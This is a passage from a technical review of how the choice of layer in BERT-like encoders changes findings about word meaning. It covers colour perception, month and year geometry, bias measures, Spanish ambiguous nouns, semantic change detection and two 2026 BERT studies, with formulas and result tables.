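No study seems to have scored every layer of ModernBERT, EuroBERT or NeoBERT (an English encoder from 2025) on word meaning out of context. Cao and colleagues come closest. Besides testing ModernBERT-large's last layer, they divided the model into four bands, averaged the layers within each and trained their relation probe on the averages. But four bands are too coarse to separate the embedding layer from the layers just above it, and the vectors also carry context because they came from single sentences.

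Cao and colleagues' comparison of ModernBERT with fastText's static vectors is more relevant. ModernBERT's last layer scored higher on five of the six relations, for example 0.23 to 0.12 on broader terms, but fastText scored higher on opposites, 0.16 to 0.07. Cao and colleagues suggest that recognising opposites depends unusually heavily on which two words are involved, and that a static vector preserves this best.

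There are reasons to expect ModernBERT's layers to differ from BERT's. Its layer 0 contains no position vector, and its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens leaves more words whole. Both changes should help the embedding layer. ModernBERT also normalises the input to each step and not the running sum, so the vector after L steps is simply

x_L = x₀ + (output of step 1) + … + (output of step L)

BERT rescales the original word vector, x₀, 24 times as it passes through the layers. In ModernBERT, x₀ passes through unchanged apart from one final normalisation, and its share of the sum shrinks only because the layers add their own outputs. This could make the word easier to identify from the upper layers than in BERT, unless the later outputs are much larger than x₀.

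The standard tests would be easy to repeat on these models, since the word pairs are public and averaging over sentences takes little compute. Raw cosines would not be enough, and standardising each coordinate might not be either, since a single direction dominated the masked-only trial of MoganBERT-TR, which has ModernBERT's architecture. A fair comparison would also need to remove such directions.

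## How the choice of layer has changed findings about what models learn

Researchers also use language models to study other subjects, such as how a word's meaning has changed over time. They first have to choose a layer and a way of extracting vectors, and in several published cases a different choice would have led to a different conclusion.

### Colour words and perceived colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* whether models trained only on text arrange colour words in the way people perceive colours. They used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common colour words and gave each the average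 position of the samples people had called by that name.

They then took vectors for these words from every layer of BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large. They either fed in each word alone or averaged its vectors over random sentences from the web or over 366 controlled sentences such as "the skirt is red".

Two methods compared the vectors with the colours. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no training. It computes the similarity of every pair of words, once from their vectors and once from their colours, and measures how well the two sets of similarities agree in rank, with 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The other method trains a linear map to predict a colour sample's CIELAB position from word vectors. It is scored by selectivity, using a control task that shuffles the colours among the samples.

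| Vectors | RSA, best layer | RSA, mean of layers | Linear map, mean of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| BERT, controlled sentences | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, word alone | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA, controlled sentences | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| fastText (one vector per word) | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence counts, three-word window | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |

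BERT's vectors for isolated words hardly match perceived colour on average when compared using representational similarity analysis (RSA), while its vectors from sentences match it moderately well. The extraction method makes little difference when the comparison uses a linear map.

The two methods disagree because RSA depends on how the words lie relative to one another, and the linear map mostly does not. This follows from how the experiment builds the map's inputs. The map predicts the colour of a sample, so each sample c needs a vector. Abdou and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words that people had used for it, weighted by how many people chose each word:

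x_c = Σ p_cw v_w, summed over the words w

Here v_w is the vector of word w and p_cw is the share of people who used it for sample c. Eighteen vectors with 1,024 numbers each are almost always linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For each word there is then a direction u_w whose dot product is 1 with that word's vector and 0 with all the others, so

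u_w · x_c = p_cw

A linear map can therefore recover the share of people who called a sample "red", whatever the vector for "red" looks like. Those shares largely determine the sample's colour, so random vectors should do nearly as well as BERT's. This would explain why almost every score in the last column lies between 0.71 and 0.76. ELECTRA's isolated words may score low because their vectors are so similar that telling them apart takes large weights, which the training penalises.

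The shuffled control doesn't detect this problem, because shuffling the colours breaks their link with the naming shares and lowers the control score for any set of vectors. Random word vectors, which Vulić and colleagues used as a control for their relation classifier, would have been a better test.

RSA is therefore the better evidence here, but its result depends on the layer. With controlled sentences, BERT's best layer scores 0.24, slightly above the 0.23 of fastText, a static embedding, but the mean over BERT's layers is lower than both, at 0.19. With only 18 words, neither difference from fastText means much. RoBERTa's best layer for isolated words scored 0.33, higher than BERT's best under any extraction method, so isolated encoding does not always fail. RSA also has a weakness in this study because it compares vectors by raw correlation, which rogue dimensions can dominate just as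 they dominate cosine similarity.

### Months, years and places

The scores for fastText and co-occurrence counts suggest that some of the colour structure comes from which words appear near each other in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail for time and geography in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Earlier researchers had found that large language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curved line, and that a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of places. Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in simple word embeddings that they built from the English Wikipedia.

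Their explanation starts from what methods such as word2vec learn. The dot product of two words' vectors approximates

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are how often each appears at all. M_ij is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

For months, M depends almost entirely on the gap between them. "March" and "April" co-occur about as much as "September" and "October". Writing C(k) for the value at a gap of k months, M_ij = C(j − i), and C is the same forwards and backwards. Multiplying this matrix by a wave that completes one cycle per year gives

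Σ C(j − i) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), summed over the months j

where λ = Σ C(k) cos(2πk/12). The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix. The corresponding sine wave is another, with the same λ. The embeddings are built from these eigenvectors, so month i gets coordinates proportional to

(cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12))

These are points on a circle, in calendar order. Waves with more cycles per year are also eigenvectors, but their amplitudes are smaller when co-occurrence fades smoothly with the gap. They bend the circle slightly in further dimensions.

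Years do not wrap around, so the same argument gives an open curve. The embeddings for years have small kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main directions of variation change slowly across the map. A linear probe can combine a few of these slowly changing directions to approximate a date or a latitude, so its success doesn't show that a model has built an explicit timeline or map.

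The circle does not require the months to appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues removed all information about co-occurrence between months and still recovered the circle with embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more with "December" than with "August", and these words are enough to put the months in order. The circle appeared with a small vocabulary of the months and ten highly seasonal words, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

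Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the vectors in Gemma 2 2B, a left-to-right model with 26 layers. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month, and took the vector of the last token. The months formed a circle and the years a curve, much as in the word embeddings. A researcher who looked only at a deep layer of Gemma could easily have attributed this structure to the model's processing of context, although counts of nearby words are enough to produce it.

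Layer 0 of the same model isn't always a fair baseline for judging what the higher layers add. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so at layer 0 the last token of "1776" is just "6", and all the years from 1700 to 2020 share ten vectors. Compared with that baseline, the whole curve would seem to come from the higher layers, but word embeddings that treat "1776" as one word show that it need not. The splitting also affects the higher layers, where years that share their last digits have similar vectors.

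Context visibly changes the representation of "May". In the word embeddings, "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. When the prompt is the month alone, it stays off the circle in every layer of Gemma. With the longer prompt, the distortion fades in deeper layers.

The match in shape does not prove that Gemma's circle comes from co-occurrence alone, because the model could produce the same shape in another way. Karkada and colleagues did not test a masked language model, but their argument should still apply, at least roughly, to BERT's embedding table, which also reflects the contexts in which words appeared in training.

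### Social bias across the layers of BERT

Measures of bias in word vectors test, for example, whether the names of professions lie closer to male words than to female ones. Bommasani and colleagues applied several such measures to every layer of BERT-base, averaging the words' vectors over 100,000 sentences in total. For gender, three of the measures gave three different patterns across the layers:

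- The cosine gap compares a profession's cosine with the average male vector and its cosine with the average female vector, and takes the size of the difference. It was nearly flat from bottom to top.
- The distance gap does the same with Euclidean distances. It was highest at the two ends of the network and lower in the middle.
- The average cosine takes a profession's mean cosine with all the gendered words, male and female together. It rose steadily to layer 11 and then fell slightly.

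A study using the average cosine would therefore conclude that bias builds up with depth, while one using the distance gap would find the middle layers least biased. The results for religion also conflicted. From layer 2 to layer 8, the average cosine rose, the distance gap fell and the cosine gap stayed roughly constant.

Much of the conflict comes from the formulas. The average cosine, as Bommasani and colleagues used it, doesn't compare the two groups. A profession with a cosine of 0.50 to every male word and every female word would score 0.50, although it is equally close to both groups. The measure therefore rises whenever all the vectors in a layer point in similar directions. Since anisotropy grows with depth in BERT-base, it probably explains most of the rise in measured bias.

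The distance gap depends on vector length, which varies between layers. When Bommasani and colleagues rescaled all vectors to the same length, the relative results matched those of the cosine gap.

The problem is clearest when models are compared. Of the eleven sets of vectors, RoBERTa-base's had the highest gender score by average cosine (0.855) and the lowest by cosine gap (0.008). Both scores make sense if nearly all of RoBERTa's vectors point the same way, because every cosine is then high and every difference between cosines is small.

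The cosine gap is the most defensible of the three, but its size is hard to compare across layers. A gap of 0.03 is relatively large if all the cosines in a layer lie between 0.80 and 0.90, but small if they lie between −0.2 and 0.6. The flat line in BERT could therefore hide a rise in relative bias. Standardising the vectors in each layer would make the comparison fairer, though Bommasani and colleagues did not try it.

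These conflicts also affect attempts to remove bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that judging such a procedure requires a reliable estimate of the bias before and after it. BERT-base and BERT-large had quite different patterns across their layers even though Google trained them on the same text, so we can't infer one model's pattern from the other's.

### Two uses of an ambiguous word

Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, wanted to know which layer best matches people's judgements about a word in context. They wrote 812 pairs of short Spanish sentences using 102 ambiguous nouns. For example, "aceite" means cooking oil in "Compró el aceite de oliva" (he or she bought the olive oil) and engine oil in "Compró el aceite de motor". Native speakers rated how related the two uses were from 1 to 5. Pairs with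 the same sense averaged 4.35, and pairs with different senses 2.11.

The main model was BETO, a 12-layer Spanish version of BERT. At each layer, Rivière and colleagues took the noun's vector in each sentence, with no averaging over further sentences, and computed the cosine distance between the two vectors. The distances at layer 12 predicted the ratings best, explaining 36% of their variance. Layer 7 explained 35%, so the last five layers added almost nothing. Layer 6 best separated pairs with the same sense from pairs with different senses.

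BERT's layers 1 to 5 match ratings of words out of context best, so this result is close to the reverse. The tasks are different enough to explain it. In the earlier formula xⱼ = w + t + eⱼ, only eⱼ depends on the particular sentence, so subtracting the vectors of two uses of "aceite" leaves

x₁ − x₂ = e₁ − e₂

Context-independent information is the same for two uses of the same word, so it can't help predict whether those uses are related. With cosine distance, it makes the prediction somewhat worse, because the shared part makes the two vectors look alike regardless of context.

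Spanish modifiers usually follow the noun, so "aceite" is the third word in both sentences and its two vectors at layer 0 are identical. The distance is zero for nearly every pair, so layer 0 can't predict the ratings at all. A study that used layer 0 here would have wrongly concluded that BETO doesn't distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, because layer 0 doesn't.

Rivière and colleagues grouped twelve models into three families and found that the pattern varied between them. In the BERT and RoBERTa families, the match with human ratings rose and then levelled off, as in BETO. In the ALBERT family, it rose and then fell substantially in the last layers, so using the last layer by default would have understated what those models represent. English models showed the same difference, but more weakly.

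People rated the sentences without full stops, but the models' distances explained more of the variance in the ratings when the models' versions ended with a full stop. The RoBERTa family was especially sensitive to this.

Even BETO's best layer fell short of human agreement. Its distances had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the average ratings, while a single person's ratings correlated at 0.77 on average with those of the others. Ratings predicted from the distances were too low for pairs with the same sense and too high for pairs with different senses. Rivière and colleagues suggest that a word's initial vector mixes all its meanings and that traces of this mixture persist in later layers. This could make different senses look too similar, but it is only part of the explanation, because a regression on any weak predictor pulls predictions toward the average and so produces the same errors.

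### Spelling mistaken for a change of meaning

Comparing uses of a word can also show whether its meaning has changed over time. In a 2020 competition, participants received sentences from two periods and had to estimate how much the meaning of each target word had changed. Annotators had rated how related pairs of uses were, and the organisers used these ratings to group the uses into senses. A word counted as changed if the mix of its senses differed between the periods. Systems that used one static vector for each word in each period beat systems based on BERT. This surprised many researchers, because BERT can represent each use separately.

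Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, traced much of the problem to spelling. They clustered a word's vectors from every sentence it appeared in, then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the word's written forms, such as singular and plural. The index is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

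In English, BERT's clusters at layer 1 matched the words' written forms very closely (0.907). At layer 12 the clusters still matched written form fairly well (0.389), but they matched the annotators' senses far less (0.116). The senses were almost unrelated to written form (0.017), so grouping by spelling was an error when the aim was to group words by sense.

In German, a change in spelling could also be mistaken for a change in meaning. "Ackergerät", a farming implement, appears as "Ackergeräth" mostly in the older texts. If the clusters follow the spelling, the older and newer uses fall into different clusters, and the method registers a change in meaning where there is none.

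Laicher and colleagues then replaced only the target word in each sentence with its dictionary form. The table shows how closely the clusters followed the original spelling, and the rank correlation between the change predicted from the clusters and the change the annotators found.

| Input and layers | English, spelling | English, change | German, spelling | German, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
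| Original word, layer 1 | 0.907 | −0.141 | 0.706 | −0.265 |
| Original word, layer 12 | 0.389 | 0.205 | 0.439 | 0.123 |
| Original word, layers 9–12 | 0.334 | 0.325 | 0.420 | 0.122 |
| Dictionary form, layer 1 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.004 | −0.170 |
| Dictionary form, layer 12 | 0.077 | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.624 |
| Dictionary form, layers 9–12 | 0.051 | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.533 |

In German, the correction raised the correlation at layer 12 from 0.123 to 0.624. In English, it removed the influence of spelling but did not improve the predictions, so something other than spelling was limiting them. Small differences between rows are unreliable because each language has only a few dozen target words, but the German gain is too large to dismiss.

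The correction also changed which layers worked best. Laicher and colleagues tried a simpler method without clusters, which averages the cosine distances between uses from the earlier period and uses from the later one. Its correlations with the annotators' results were as follows.

| Input and layers | English | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word, layers 1 and 12 | 0.455 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
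| Original word, layers 9–12 | 0.571 | 0.407 | 0.554 |
| Dictionary form, layers 1 and 12 | 0.455 | 0.731 | 0.602 |
| Dictionary form, layers 9–12 | 0.547 | 0.516 | 0.531 |

With the original words, layer 1 appears to damage the result and only the upper layers appear useful. With dictionary forms, the combination that includes layer 1 is the best in German and Swedish. Layer 1 therefore seems to carry useful information about context that spelling had obscured. In support of this, using dictionary forms lowered the correlation between spelling and predicted change for layers 1 and 12 together from 0.554 to 0.271 in German and from 0.730 to 0.176 in Swedish.

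The Swedish results need some caution, because a measure that uses sentences from only one period, and so can't detect change, reached correlations of 0.550 and 0.562. Words with many senses are more likely to count as changed in this data, and the average distance partly reflects how varied a word's uses are.

Spelling, like word frequency, is context-independent information in the strict sense. Low layers stay close to the word as written, which is why they do well on ratings of words out of context and poorly here.

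### Layer choices in two studies of BERT from 2026

Recent studies of BERT still choose layers in different ways. *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion* and a study by Liu and Wu both examine how BERT-base represents an abstract property of a word or sentence, but one uses a common default and the other compares all the layers.

*A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings* examines nouns whose usual type clashes with their context. In "the stadium was roaring", the noun is a place but the verb normally takes people as its subject. The study averages the last four layers and links each noun to the ten nouns in other sentences with the most similar vectors. It never links two uses of the same noun, which prevents matches based on identical spelling, the simplest form of the problem that Laicher and colleagues found.

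In the 81 sentences where a noun's own type clashed with the type its context called for, 50% of the noun's neighbours had its own type and 17% had the context's type. When the noun was masked, these figures were 18% and 36%. The unmasked vectors alone would have suggested that these layers mostly represent the noun's own type, but the masked vectors show that the context's type is available too. The unmasked result would probably favour the noun's own type even more in lower layers, because the word itself accounts for more of a vector there, but the study doesn't compare layers.

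Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, compared BERT's layers using 800 sentences from fiction, divided equally among four sentence patterns, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". At each layer, they took the vector of the marker that opens every input and measured how well these vectors clustered by pattern. Separation was greatest at layer 4, but the score there was only about −0.072 on a scale where 0 means no separation and −1 means perfect separation, so the clusters still overlapped heavily.

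Linear probes identified the pattern with over 90% accuracy from layer 2 upwards, with no peak at layer 4. This is compatible with the clustering result, since a probe can ignore the directions that blur the clusters. But a researcher would conclude that the patterns are in the middle layers from clustering alone, and in almost every layer from probing alone.

The baselines are the weak point of this study. The opening marker has the same vector in every sentence at layer 0, so it carries no information there, and any later separation looks like a gain. Liu and Wu also report probe accuracy near the chance level of 25% at layer 1, even for the vectors of verbs and objects, which is hard to explain. In sentences like "He fought his way to the top", the object is always "way", so a probe on the object should recognise that quarter of the sentences from the word alone and, by guessing on the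 rest, reach about 50% overall. The sharp rise between layers 1 and 2 is therefore doubtful evidence that BERT identifies the pattern there, and the study has no control for how well the words alone predict the pattern.
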